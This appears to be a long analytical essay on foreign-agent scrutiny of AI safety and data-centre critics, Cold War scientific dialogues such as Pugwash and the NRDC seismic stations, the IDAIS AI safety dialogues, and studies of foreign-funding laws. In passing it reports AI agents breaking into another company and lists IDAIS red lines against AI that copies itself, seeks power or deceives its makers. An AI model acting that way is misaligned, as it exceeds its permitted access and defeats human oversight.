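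On 16 September the Justice Department published a notice on the penalties for unregistered foreign agents. Klippenstein reads it as a warning that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals in public, even at a demonstration, must notify the government. The phrases he quotes support this reading, but *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, quotes a longer passage in which the obligations apply only when a person "acts in the United States as an agent". A protester who agrees with China is not thereby its agent, and the notice could not have changed the law on that point.

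Klippenstein reported that the notice named no particular protests. He inferred that it was aimed at AI's opponents from posts the president had made two days before. His guess is plausible, but the department also had broader reasons to publish a warning after a year and a half of confused signals on enforcement. The notice also covers Section 951, a criminal law on agents of foreign governments that prosecutors mostly use in cases resembling espionage. A private foundation's grantee has little to fear from that law unless the grantee takes instructions from a government.

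Even a legally accurate warning can intimidate people when the president has just called them traitors. A small AI safety group with one Estonian donor might cancel a meeting in Congress because it can't afford a lawyer to explain what the warning means.

### Direction, or shared opinions

OpenAI's evidence of covert Chinese activity is stronger than most of what the congressional letters cite. OpenAI reported in June that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China (*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, 2026). Users in one group wrote prompts in Chinese, posed as Americans from various backgrounds on social media, and produced posts criticising American data centres, according to OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026). The other group made comments and cartoons attacking US technology policy and tariffs, and used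 ChatGPT to help design systems for monitoring social media (*“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign*, 2026).

OpenAI needs data centres and gains if the public distrusts people who oppose them, but unlike outsiders, it could see the accounts' prompts. Its findings show that somebody in China tried to exploit the argument over data centres, but not that the operation created the opposition. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* concluded that the operation had achieved "basically nothing". Accounts run by people pretending to be Americans are also poor evidence that real American groups take orders from Beijing.

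The Bitcoin Policy Institute has weaker evidence and a similar interest. Sam Lyman, who wrote its report, was previously public policy director at Riot Platforms, a digital assets and AI infrastructure company, and later wrote speeches for Trump's treasury secretary. His interests don't make the report wrong, and many of the grants he lists appear in published tax filings. The report's problems are mostly in what he infers from those grants.

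Lyman writes that a "significant portion" of the $2 billion from foreign-linked donors now reaches organisations driving the campaign against data centres. The only total he gives for such organisations is $39 million, shared by 12 groups, or about 2 per cent of the $2 billion. This was general funding, and some of it may have paid for unrelated work. Lyman's clearest example is a $1.255 million grant that the Wyss Foundation made in 2024 to the charitable arm of Americans for Financial Reform, a campaign group that signed the moratorium letter in December 2025. He doesn't show that the foundation asked for the signature. The letter had more than 230 signatories, and he names six that received money from Wyss or Oak.

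The report also treats ordinary politics as suspicious. The Sanders bill resembled the coalition's demands and appeared 107 days after its letter, which Lyman considers typical of coordinated advocacy. There probably was coordination, since campaign groups routinely give sympathetic politicians their demands and hope for a bill, but this doesn't suggest that a foreign government took part.

The report, and later Cotton, presented a police accusation as an established finding. In a case against the Indian news site NewsClick, Delhi police accused the Chinese government of being the "ultimate paymaster" of Singham's network. Lyman first attributes this claim to a police charge sheet, but his conclusion says the Chinese source of the money has been "judicially identified". Cotton then told the Justice Department that "various investigations have found" the Chinese government to be the paymaster.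 Neither cites a court ruling that says so.

Singham is a more reasonable subject for investigation. His groups have received very large sums, and reports of shared staff and offices suggest that he may have had more control than an ordinary donor. Because he lives in Shanghai, he could count as a foreign principal despite his American citizenship. Prosecutors could then try to prove that a group lobbied at his request, without showing that any money or instruction came from Beijing. But such a case would establish only that Singham directed his own charities. Tricontinental published its criticism of American chip policy a year before the main controls on AI chips, which is consistent with either Chinese guidance or the sincere beliefs of a Marxist think tank.

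Lyman acknowledges that investigators still need to determine whether his three channels formally coordinate. His report documents agreement, foreign-linked money and, in Singham's case, close cooperation among American groups, but it doesn't show that the Chinese government directed the campaign against data centres.

An older case shows why this distinction matters. In 1951 prosecutors charged the Peace Information Center, an American group campaigning for a ban on nuclear weapons, with failing to register under FARA. They also charged five of its officers, including the writer W. E. B. Du Bois. The group had circulated a petition from an international peace movement close to Moscow. The judge acquitted the defendants before the case reached the jury, because the government had not shown that they acted as agents of a foreign principal. By contrast, the aviator Laura Ingalls had taken a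 salary from the German embassy to argue against American entry into the Second World War. Du Bois won in court, but his group had already closed, and the State Department later denied him a passport for years. Officials soon regarded the Pugwash meetings of Soviet and Western scientists with similar suspicion.

### Who was investigated, charged or penalised

| Person or group | Main activity | What officials did | Known charge or penalty |
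|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI | AI safety and policy research | A senator asked the Justice Department for its records, November 2024 | None |
| Neville Roy Singham | Funding left-wing groups | Congressional inquiries, and a reported grand jury investigation | None |
| The People's Forum | Left-wing activism | House inquiry and subpoena | None |
| Tricontinental and BreakThrough News | Left-wing research and media | House inquiries and a request for tax review | None |
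| Wyss and Oak grantees that signed the moratorium letter | Mostly environmental and economic campaigns | Members of Congress asked for investigations of foreign-funded groups | None |
| American AI safety groups | Research and advocacy on severe AI risks | No known FARA investigation | None |

No AI safety group has suffered anything comparable to what happened to Dynasty or Greenpeace India. But answering a subpoena costs money even if the investigation leads nowhere, and a grand jury can scare off donors before prosecutors charge anyone. Energy Foundation China, whose case also involves FARA, has likewise faced letters and demands for documents from its critics but no known charges.

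The Senate panel may have done less visible harm by giving other senators who want to hear from Chinese AI safety scientists a reason not to invite them. Cotton described Xue's university as a crown jewel of China's strategy of combining military and civilian technology, and treated its presence in the Capitol as evidence of foreign influence. Opponents of data centres would lose little if such invitations stopped, but many AI safety groups think the worst risks can't be controlled without Chinese cooperation.

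### American money as protection

A group funded entirely by American donors avoids some legal trouble. For example, a grant from Coefficient normally involves no foreign principal. The group would also be safer from reports like Lyman's, which trace money from a foreign donor to American recipients. It would still need to be careful about requests from abroad, because FARA can apply even when no one is paid.

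That method would make some prominent AI safety groups look suspicious. Jaan Tallinn is Estonian, and Vitalik Buterin, the Future of Life Institute's main donor, is a Canadian born in Russia. A critic could connect Buterin's cryptocurrency to the institute's call for a ban on superintelligence, as Lyman connected Wyss to the moratorium. The connection would be accurate, but it would not show whether Buterin asked for the ban.

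Domestic money gives much less protection from political attack. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding a network of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics quoted in the article said the network pushed Washington to focus on speculative dangers and to adopt rules that would favour leading AI companies. The money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, an American citizen, so critics objected to a billionaire's private influence on government. They had a fair point, since voters have no more say over Moskovitz's grants than over Wyss's.

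David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, broadened the criticism into an attack on effective altruism and its donors. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Tallinn had led the company's first large funding round in 2021 and Moskovitz had taken part, so people who suspected a financial motive could cite their investments. By 2026 Sacks was also warning that resistance to AI would help Beijing. Klippenstein quotes him saying that some measures would "just hand the whole ball game to China". Critics who take this view can attack a group that has no foreign donor, because they judge it by whom its policies would help.

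Private companies can also pressure domestically funded groups. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, including the AI policy group Encode and the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI wanted to know, among other things, whether Musk had funded them. Encode said he had not funded it. OpenAI had a plausible legal reason to ask about a rival's role, but the small groups still had to spend time and money replying.

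American money removes the easiest legal argument against a group, but does little to reduce the hostility behind it. The Centre for the Governance of AI had an American funder and still faced a FARA complaint, and Moskovitz's grantees faced accusations of hidden influence without any foreign donor. Having several unrelated donors and a public list of grants would probably help more against accusations of secrecy, but wouldn't satisfy politicians who oppose any slowing of AI.

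### The rule revision and the new Congress

The Justice Department has been rewriting its FARA regulations since 2021 and published a full proposal in January 2025. Jenner & Block's *Bondi DOJ Pivots on Approach to National Security Enforcement* reported early assessments that the proposal would narrow exemptions for commercial activities and so expand the department's powers. The latest plan may be milder. Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) reports that the department said in August it was considering a final rule with many of the proposed changes and expected to expand exemptions that companies and law firms rely on.

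AI safety groups may gain little from the announced changes, because they do not mention the academic exemption. The groups would benefit more if the final rule clarified when work "predominantly" serves a foreign interest. A group whose policy research mainly served Americans could then be more confident of its legal position when a British partner made a request. The department has not set a publication date.

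The Bitcoin Policy Institute wants Congress to go further and require public disclosure of foreign funding for policy advocacy by American non-profits. Such a law would apply even without evidence of a request or direction, so it could cover a gift from Tallinn that FARA does not. If it only required groups to name their donors, as many already do, the burden would be modest. The risk would be greater if the government later added an official label or a spending cap.

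In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January 2027. Cotton and the Republican House committee chairmen will lose their chairs and the power to set hearings and issue subpoenas. House subpoenas lapse at the end of each Congress, so the demand to The People's Forum will expire unless the new leadership renews it. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with more hearings and subpoenas. AI companies may receive more subpoenas than AI's critics do.

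The Justice Department will still answer to Trump, and a grand jury investigation doesn't depend on who controls Congress. Some Democrats also make the argument about China. Senator Mark Warner called the data-centre moratorium "idiocy" that would help China in the AI race, and Senator John Fetterman called it "China First". An AI safety group that asks the new Congress to slow AI development will probably have to answer the same objection from some Democrats.

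## Privately funded scientific contact between rival states

Senators objected to scientists from rival states long before Bernie Sanders invited two from China. In June 1961 Thomas Dodd, a leading member of the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, went on television in Cleveland to attack a series of private disarmament conferences. According to a letter summarised in BRACERS, a catalogue of the philosopher Bertrand Russell's papers, Dodd said the Soviet scientists who attended were political tools of an international conspiracy and deceived the Americans they met.

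Diplomats now call such meetings Track II dialogues. In them, experts from rival states talk unofficially about matters their governments find hard to discuss. Supporters say these talks have helped bring about arms treaties. This is hard to check because governments often allow contact when relations are already improving, so a treaty that follows a meeting might have come without it.

### Pugwash and Cyrus Eaton

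In July 1955 Bertrand Russell read out a manifesto, signed by Albert Einstein and others, that called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Within days Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born industrialist in Cleveland, offered to pay for the meeting if it took place at his lodge in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Russell's group turned him down and planned to meet in New Delhi. After the Suez crisis of 1956 disrupted travel, they accepted Eaton's offer. In July 1957 twenty-two scientists from ten countries, four of them from the Soviet Union, met at the lodge.

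As Sachse (2020) recounts in *Patronage Impossible*, Eaton was the only funder of the first two conferences. His office staff typed up each day's proceedings overnight and later sent a questionnaire to 35,000 scientists. The organisers soon tried to manage without him. Public money paid for most of the third conference, in Austria in 1958, but the Americans still had to raise $24,000 for travel, and Eaton gave $10,000 of it. The fourth conference used none of his money. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran the conferences, later judged it less effective than the earlier ones, probably because it was badly organised. The scientists met at Eaton's lodge again a month after the fourth conference.

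Eaton liked publicity and openly admired the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In 1958 he said on national television that America's surveillance of its own citizens was more extensive than the Gestapo's. The House Committee on Un-American Activities announced a subpoena but never served it. In May 1960 Khrushchev wrecked a summit in Paris over an American spy plane, then chatted with Eaton in front of the press at the airport before flying out on 19 May. That summer Eaton received the Lenin Peace Prize. He also held his own retreats at the lodge under the Pugwash name, and newspapers rarely distinguished them from the scientists' conferences.

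In September 1960 a news agency quoted Eaton as saying that the next conference would take place in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. Three American scientists on the organising committee, already frustrated with him, published a letter stating that Eaton had not started the conferences, had no say in their content and could no longer pay for them.

Eaton seems to have had little control over what the scientists discussed, so his publicity did more damage than any interference. The committee could correct newspaper stories but could not stop him from talking about a cause he had funded. His reputation also affected people who had never taken his money. Several American scientists withdrew from the Moscow conference because they feared attacks at home during the presidential campaign, and Rotblat had to postpone it until after the election. Eaton was only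 one reason for their fear, since attending a conference in Moscow was risky for them anyway.

### What the two governments suspected

The staff of the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee published a 139-page analysis of the Pugwash conferences in 1961. Its first conclusion, which a Federation of American Scientists newsletter reprinted, was that people with a significant record of supporting Communist causes had helped to start them. This was accurate, since the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a communist, had added the call for a conference to the manifesto. But Russell, who worked with him on it, was firmly anti-communist. A second staff analysis, *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964), dealt with Soviet attempts to influence the meetings.

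The senators were right that Soviet delegates were not independent. They needed their leaders' permission to attend, and their translator, Vladimir Pavlichenko, worked for the KGB. Some delegates still spoke privately with Western colleagues on walks. In June 1960 the organisers were so eager to be rid of Eaton that they planned to give his assistant's secretarial duties to Pavlichenko.

The American delegates also had constraints, though much looser ones. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who used Soviet archives, notes that some delegates kept in close contact with the White House. In the early 1960s the State Department barred members of an official arms control advisory board from pursuing separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. Evangelista also notes in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) that Soviet hawks accused the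 conferences of serving Western imperialism.

State control was partly an advantage. Eugene Rabinowitch, one of the three Americans who broke with Eaton, thought the conferences were most important as a way to pass messages between governments. A Soviet physicist with no access to the Kremlin would have been freer to speak but less useful as a messenger.

### What historians credit Pugwash with

The Pugwash Conferences and Joseph Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, review historians' claims about the conferences' influence. One historian credits the meetings with ideas that shaped the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Another calls the scientists "icebreakers" for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

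American scientists argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through the other's defences. They also argued that peace depended on each side being able to retaliate. Soviet scientists at first rejected this reasoning, and Evangelista describes how hard their American colleagues worked to persuade them. The Soviet government later signed a treaty based on the Americans' reasoning.

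But the Soviet leaders also heard the argument directly from American officials in 1967, and missile defence was expensive and unreliable. Some of the archival evidence is also biased. One of Evangelista's most valuable documents is a 1972 report by the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, who was trying to justify continued state support and so had a strong incentive to claim success.

The case that Pugwash helped bring about the 1963 treaty is weaker. The governments had been negotiating over a test ban since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave both leaders a powerful reason to finish. Pugwash may have helped with technical questions such as how to detect cheating, but it is unlikely to have created the political will for a treaty. Kraft and Sachse themselves call its influence inside governments a thorny question.

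### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

On 6 August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, suggesting that the Soviets might be cheating with small underground tests. That October Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, suggested to the American physicist Frank von Hippel that a credible outside group might check.

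According to *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019), von Hippel found three candidates. An international group of parliamentarians could not take part unless the United States joined the moratorium. A seismologist at the US Geological Survey was willing, but the administration would not let his agency participate. That left Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group best known for suing the government.

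Cochran first thought of putting seismic stations around the American test site in Nevada to expose secret tests. He realised nobody would fund a project that seemed to favour the Soviet Union, so he proposed stations in both countries. On 28 May 1986 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed an agreement for three stations around each country's main test site.

#### Who paid and who agreed

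American foundations paid for the NRDC's part, though accounts differ on how much they gave at the start. Von Hippel and Kurokawa put it at $1 million. In the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), Cochran remembers leaving a meeting of funders in New York with half a million dollars from each of three foundations, and more to follow. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) estimated the first year's cost at $2.4 million. The host state also contributed, since the Soviet side built the permanent stations in Kazakhstan.

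The US government neither approved nor forbade the project. Before the agreement, the NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, briefed the deputy secretary of state, whom he knew. In reply, DeWind was asked to keep American policy in mind but was not told to stay at home. His contacts later helped speed up permission to ship the seismometers.

It is less clear who approved the project in Moscow. According to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), Velikhov sought government approval over a weekend before signing. Cochran says in his interview that Velikhov never got all the permissions he needed. When the Americans reached Moscow in early July with 20 tons of equipment, officials told them they could not go to the test site. Cochran then signed a memorandum accepting that the project did not need to record nuclear tests, and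 the officials let the team travel to Kazakhstan. The team set up the first station on 9 July, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*.

Velikhov later told von Hippel that hardliners in the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's highest body, had strongly opposed the plan. When Gorbachev suggested dropping it, Velikhov replied that the Americans were already there. The story is second-hand and flatters Velikhov, but it fits Cochran's memory of missing permits. The project had a signed agreement with a state academy and a patron close to Gorbachev, and at first these mattered more than the consent of the whole government.

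#### What the stations could detect

Opponents of a test ban worried that the Soviet Union could hide an explosion behind an earthquake. Seismologists can look for such an explosion by filtering out low frequencies, where an earthquake's signal is strongest. In recordings from a Norwegian station in September 1979, a distant earthquake dominated the band from 1.2 to 3.2 hertz, but a spike from a small Soviet nuclear test stood out clearly between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz.

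The team therefore chose seismometers that could record high frequencies. It began with portable instruments on the surface. The three permanent stations, at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, were to have instruments in boreholes about 300 feet deep, away from surface noise. Karkaralinsk was about 180 kilometres from the test site. The NRDC expected the finished stations to detect explosions at the site as small as a few tons of conventional explosive, far below the treaty limit of 150,000 tons.

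A cheater might also muffle a test by setting it off in a huge underground cavern. Opponents of the ban claimed this could weaken the signal by a factor of 300, a figure von Hippel and his colleagues consider exaggerated. Even with that reduction, a one-kiloton test would look like an ordinary explosion of about 3.3 tons, roughly the smallest the NRDC hoped to detect. Anything much smaller could have escaped detection, as could a test far from the known site.

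The project did not catch or rule out a muffled nuclear test. Soviet testing had stopped by the time the stations opened, and under the memorandum the Americans had no right to record tests if testing resumed. In September 1987 the scientists set off three large chemical explosions to check how well the rock carried high-frequency waves and how sensitive the stations were. They gathered good evidence on what nearby stations could detect. They also showed that the Soviet Union would let foreigners install such equipment, which many American politicians had doubted.

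#### How Washington reacted

The administration would not let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed Nevada sites unless they also watched an American nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, a method that measures the size of a large explosion by tracking its shock wave along a cable in a nearby hole. CORRTEX suited the administration's preferred goal, better checks on the 150-kiloton limit, but was of little use for policing a complete ban. The Soviet scientists first visited the United States in November 1986 without seeing the sites, and did not get to Nevada until 1988.

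Congress was more impressed by the project. On 8 August 1986, a month after the first station opened, the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for a year for nuclear tests above one kiloton. The NRDC reported that the project had influenced several moderates, including the Democrat Les Aspin. Christopher Paine, the congressional aide who devised the measure, recalls in the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Christopher Paine Oral History* that even supporters of a test ban had thought it would fail. Both sources wanted a ban and may have overstated the project's influence, but the timing of the vote and its unexpected result make some effect plausible.

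The effect on policy was slower and harder to trace. Negotiators dropped the House measure in October, days before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. Congress forced a halt to American tests in October 1992. Von Hippel credits the halt to pressure that had been building since 1986, but by 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed and the military case for testing was much weaker.

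In 1988 the two governments ran a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side measured a nuclear test on the other's territory. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* credits the scientists with proposing the experiment and breaking the deadlock, and the Russian researchers Амрамина and Пилипенко also conclude that the scientists' work got the negotiations moving. But the NRDC's own report mentions that Reagan invited Soviet observers to an American test in April 1986, a month before the private agreement, so the whole idea can't have originated with the project. The project may have made the exchange easier for Soviet officials to accept, since Americans had been working near their test site for two years.

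### What followed from the project

The NRDC had offered from the start to hand the stations over to the US government. Paine later drafted legislation that moved them to the Air Force. The Air Force then paid the same American scientists to continue the work, which had become respectable after private donors took the early risk of funding it.

Velikhov used his new contacts to promote Gorbachev's policy of openness, so critics had some reason to call the project Soviet public relations. But openness could also embarrass Moscow. In 1987 he took an American delegation, including three members of Congress, to a large radar station near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Pentagon said the radar was for directing missile defences and broke the 1972 treaty. The visitors' measurements suggested that it was only an early-warning radar, but the treaty did not allow one in that location. Two years later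 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and the government began to demolish the radar.

The clearest case of private contact changing policy came out of later workshops that the NRDC and the Federation of American Scientists organised with a Soviet foreign ministry official. In Washington in October 1991, Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested to a Soviet deputy minister that the Soviet Union could dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. The two governments adopted the plan. Between 1993 and 2013, uranium from about 20,000 warheads supplied roughly half the fuel for American nuclear power stations, and Russia earned about $17 billion.

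The evidence that Neff's proposal led to the deal is unusually good, because we know when he made it and to whom, and the deal followed soon after. But the Soviet economy was collapsing, so the official he approached badly needed something to sell, and the same proposal might have failed a few years earlier.

*The paradox of state strength* (2009) offers an explanation for the successes under Gorbachev. It argues that disarmament advocates had considerable influence on Soviet policy in the 1980s, including on nuclear testing, but had less after 1989, even though they were freer to promote their views. A centralised state is hard to enter, but an outsider who reaches the leader's adviser can sometimes change policy quickly. The same could apply in China, which is also centralised, but only if an adviser like Velikhov wants to help.

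### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the closest AI equivalent of Pugwash. Four scientists convened the first meeting in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that began as a project of FAR.AI, has organised later meetings with partners including Chinese institutions.

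IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists four meetings, each of which produced a public statement.

| Date | Place | What the statement called for |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Near Oxford | Coordinated regulation, and at least a third of developers' AI research budgets for safety |
| March 2024 | Beijing | "Red lines" against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, deceives its makers, helps build weapons of mass destruction or carries out serious cyberattacks |
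| September 2024 | Venice | Joint preparation for AI emergencies, proof from developers that their systems respect red lines, and international funds for research on safety and verification |
| July 2025 | Shanghai | Proof from developers that advanced systems will stay under human control, and red lines that outsiders can verify |

Yao signed the first three statements, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, signed those from Beijing and Venice, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a FAR.AI page. Hinton and Yao both attended the Shanghai meeting. The participants were eminent enough to get officials' attention, as Rabinowitch had wanted for Pugwash.

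It is unclear who paid for each meeting. The philanthropist Nicolas Berggruen owned the building in Venice where the scientists met, and his institute's magazine, Noema, published their statement as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. If FAR.AI's general budget helped pay for the early meetings, some of the money may have come from the American funders that support most of the field. IDAIS would be easier to defend if it published each meeting's donors. The Venice statement asked philanthropists to contribute to the new research funds, so a suspicious official could easily ask who had paid for the discussion.

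The meetings in Beijing and Shanghai took place openly, so the Chinese authorities evidently did not object. They may have liked the message, or only seen no harm in hosting famous scientists.

### Official talks on AI

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The first IDAIS meeting came a few weeks before the presidents' agreement. Diplomats prepare such agreements for months, so the scientists probably had little influence on this one.

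After the talks lapsed, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to a new round in Beijing in May 2026. According to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), the two governments agreed in September to continue the talks and proposed to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI was also on the agenda when Xi spent three days at the White House that month.

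The alert system resembles the emergency planning that the Venice statement had proposed two years earlier, but governments could also have taken the idea from elsewhere, such as the 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to warn each other of nuclear accidents. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model and the break-in at Hugging Face had also given officials a more urgent reason to act than any scientists' statement. There were unofficial channels besides IDAIS, too. An American featured in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) had spent seven years in a separate Track II dialogue with China on AI and national security. Without testimony or documents from officials, nobody can tell which of these channels mattered, if any did.

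There is a better case that IDAIS influenced China's own policy. Its Beijing statement of March 2024, signed by senior Chinese scientists, warned against AI that seeks power, and six months later a Chinese standards committee included the same danger in its safety framework. But IDAIS may have been only one of several routes by which the idea reached the committee.

### Helping Beijing, or mere talk

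Critics in Washington doubt that Chinese scientists can speak freely, and fear that meetings help Beijing learn American secrets or persuade Americans to slow down. The first concern is reasonable, given that the Soviet delegates had a KGB translator. A Chinese professor with a state salary is unlikely to criticise Chinese policy in front of foreigners, so Americans should not treat agreement at such a meeting as independent evidence of what Beijing intends.

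Former US officials answer that Washington also learns about China's advances, risks and weaknesses from talks, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Their reply is about government talks but applies to private ones too, though it doesn't show which side learns more. American companies have the stronger models, and therefore more to lose if a participant is careless. IDAIS limits that risk because it publishes general principles and doesn't require anyone to share models or code. An AI version of the seismic project would carry more risk.

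Khrushchev complained that the Pugwash scientists only talked, while the decision-makers were elsewhere. IDAIS is open to the same charge, since its statements bind nobody. The Beijing red line against cyberattacks did not stop OpenAI from building agents that later broke into another company. Governments also have other priorities. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in consultations before one AI governance session, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

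Defenders of these dialogues can reply that Pugwash had been meeting for 15 years before the missile defence treaty, and that personal contacts are worth having before a crisis. That is a fair reason to continue modest funding, but a donor who accepts it needs to decide what would count as failure, because otherwise the organisers of any dialogue can claim that its results are still to come.

### How the three cases differ

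| | Pugwash | Seismic project | IDAIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who started it | Russell and fellow scientists | American and Soviet physicists | Western and Chinese AI scientists |
| Whose money | Eaton at first, then mixed private and public money | American foundations, with help from the Soviet Academy | Unclear, probably mostly Western philanthropy |
| Formal consent of the host state | Not needed for a meeting at Eaton's lodge, but Soviet delegates needed permission to travel | Signed agreement with the Soviet Academy, despite objections in the Politburo | No known agreement, but two meetings took place openly in China |
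| Technical task | Discussion of technical problems, but no joint experiment | Installing and testing seismic stations | None beyond drafting proposals |
| Public results | Some public statements, with other papers going only to participants and governments | Data shared with Congress and published in journals | A public statement after each meeting |

Eaton drew public attention himself, whereas the foundations that funded the NRDC stayed so far in the background that participants disagree about how much they gave. The administration's quarrel with the NRDC was mostly about visas and test-ban policy. The technical task also helped, because a member of Congress who distrusted every Soviet scientist could still look at a seismogram. Members of Congress have no similar way to check a statement about AI red lines.

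All three projects began when some leaders already wanted more contact and might have found another way to arrange it, so it is hard to tell how much difference the projects made. Pugwash began after Stalin's death, when both blocs were looking for new ways to talk. The American seismologists arrived after Gorbachev had stopped testing, so their project can't explain his decision. IDAIS began just as China was about to attend Britain's AI summit and Xi was preparing to meet Biden.

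Private funding made the clearest difference where official cooperation was blocked. In 1986 the Soviet side was willing to admit American seismologists, but the Reagan administration would not let the US Geological Survey take part. Without the foundations' money, the stations would probably have opened years later or not at all. IDAIS has not yet produced anything comparable. Since the US and Chinese governments are again discussing AI directly, a private dialogue would have to do something that their officials can't or won't.

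## What cross-national studies show about causes and effects

Russia, India, China and Hungary are among the best-known states that restrict foreign money, so we can't tell from them how common such laws are or what usually causes them. Political scientists have tried to find out by recording which countries passed restrictive laws and when, then looking for what those countries had in common.

### How far the laws have spread

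*Hands Off My Regime!* (Dupuy, Ron and Prakash, 2016) found that 39 of 153 low- and middle-income countries adopted laws restricting foreign aid to domestic non-profits between 1993 and 2012. *Contentions over World Culture*, by Bromley, Schofer and Longhofer, counted more than 60 countries worldwide with such laws by 2015. *Do Good Fences Make Good Neighbours?* uses a list of 65 countries up to 2016, about a third of the world's states.

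Broader definitions produce different totals. *Pushing Back or Backing Down?* (Right, Springman and Wibbels, 2025) counts any law that significantly restricted non-profits in countries receiving aid, whether or not it concerned foreign money. *The Assault on Civil Society* (Chaudhry, 2022) includes violence as well as laws.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dupuy and colleagues | Foreign-funding laws in low- and middle-income countries | 1993–2012 | 39 |
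| Bromley, Schofer and Longhofer | Foreign-funding laws worldwide | 1994–2015 | Over 60 |
| *Do Good Fences Make Good Neighbours?* | Foreign-funding laws worldwide | 1993–2016 | 65 |
| Right and colleagues | Any significant restrictive law in aid-receiving countries | 2005–2019 | 60 |
| Chaudhry | Any repression of non-profits, by law or violence | About three decades | Over 130 |

*Illiberal Norm Diffusion* (Glasius, Schalk and de Lange, 2020), which tracked 11 kinds of legal restriction in 96 countries, provides the best evidence on how fast restrictions spread. They were rare for most of the 1990s and began to rise noticeably in 1997. By 2016 the average number per country had at least quadrupled in states that were not full democracies and roughly tripled in democracies, from 0.47 to 1.47. These averages overstate the worldwide level because the data come mostly from reports by advocacy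 groups, which seldom cover countries without restrictions.

These counts all end before a new group of laws was passed. Georgia's government proposed a law on foreign influence in 2023 and withdrew it after large protests. In May 2024 parliament passed nearly the same law over the president's veto. The law required non-profits and media with more than 20 per cent of their income from abroad to register as "pursuing the interests of a foreign power". Less than a year later, in April 2025, parliament added what the government called a translation of FARA, with up to five years in prison, and then required government consent for foreign grants.

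In 2024, Kyrgyzstan passed a law resembling Russia's. El Salvador passed a foreign agents law in 2025 that puts a 30 per cent tax on money from abroad. A current total would have to add laws like these and subtract repealed ones, such as Ethiopia's and Hungary's. It would probably exceed 65, but not by much, because many of the countries that passed new laws already had older ones. Devex's *How restrictive laws and hostile politics harm global philanthropy* reports that an Indiana University index of 95 economies for 2025 lists the spread of "foreign agent" laws as a growing obstacle, although conditions for philanthropy were still fairly good in most of the economies.

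### Competitive elections and foreign aid

Dupuy and colleagues looked for causes using event history analysis, estimating which conditions made a country without a funding law more likely to adopt one in a given year. They found that multiplying a country's foreign aid by about 2.7 (one unit on a logarithmic scale) raised the probability of a law by 6.7 per cent. More aid combined with a recent competitive election raised it by 11 per cent.

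They attribute this to the government's fear of its opponents. A government that has just won a hard election may believe that foreign money helped the other side, and now has the authority to cut it off. In Good Authority's *Across the globe, governments are cracking down on civic organizations* (2017), the same researchers describe the effect of aid alone as modest.

Their measure of foreign money is a poor one for this question because it covers all aid from all sources, including money that a government itself receives and spends on roads or hospitals. If aid to the health ministry rises along with the risk of a law, that doesn't show that grants to activists provoked the law. Glasius and colleagues also object that focusing on countries that need aid exaggerates what governments have to lose, since an oil-rich state can restrict non-profits at little financial cost.

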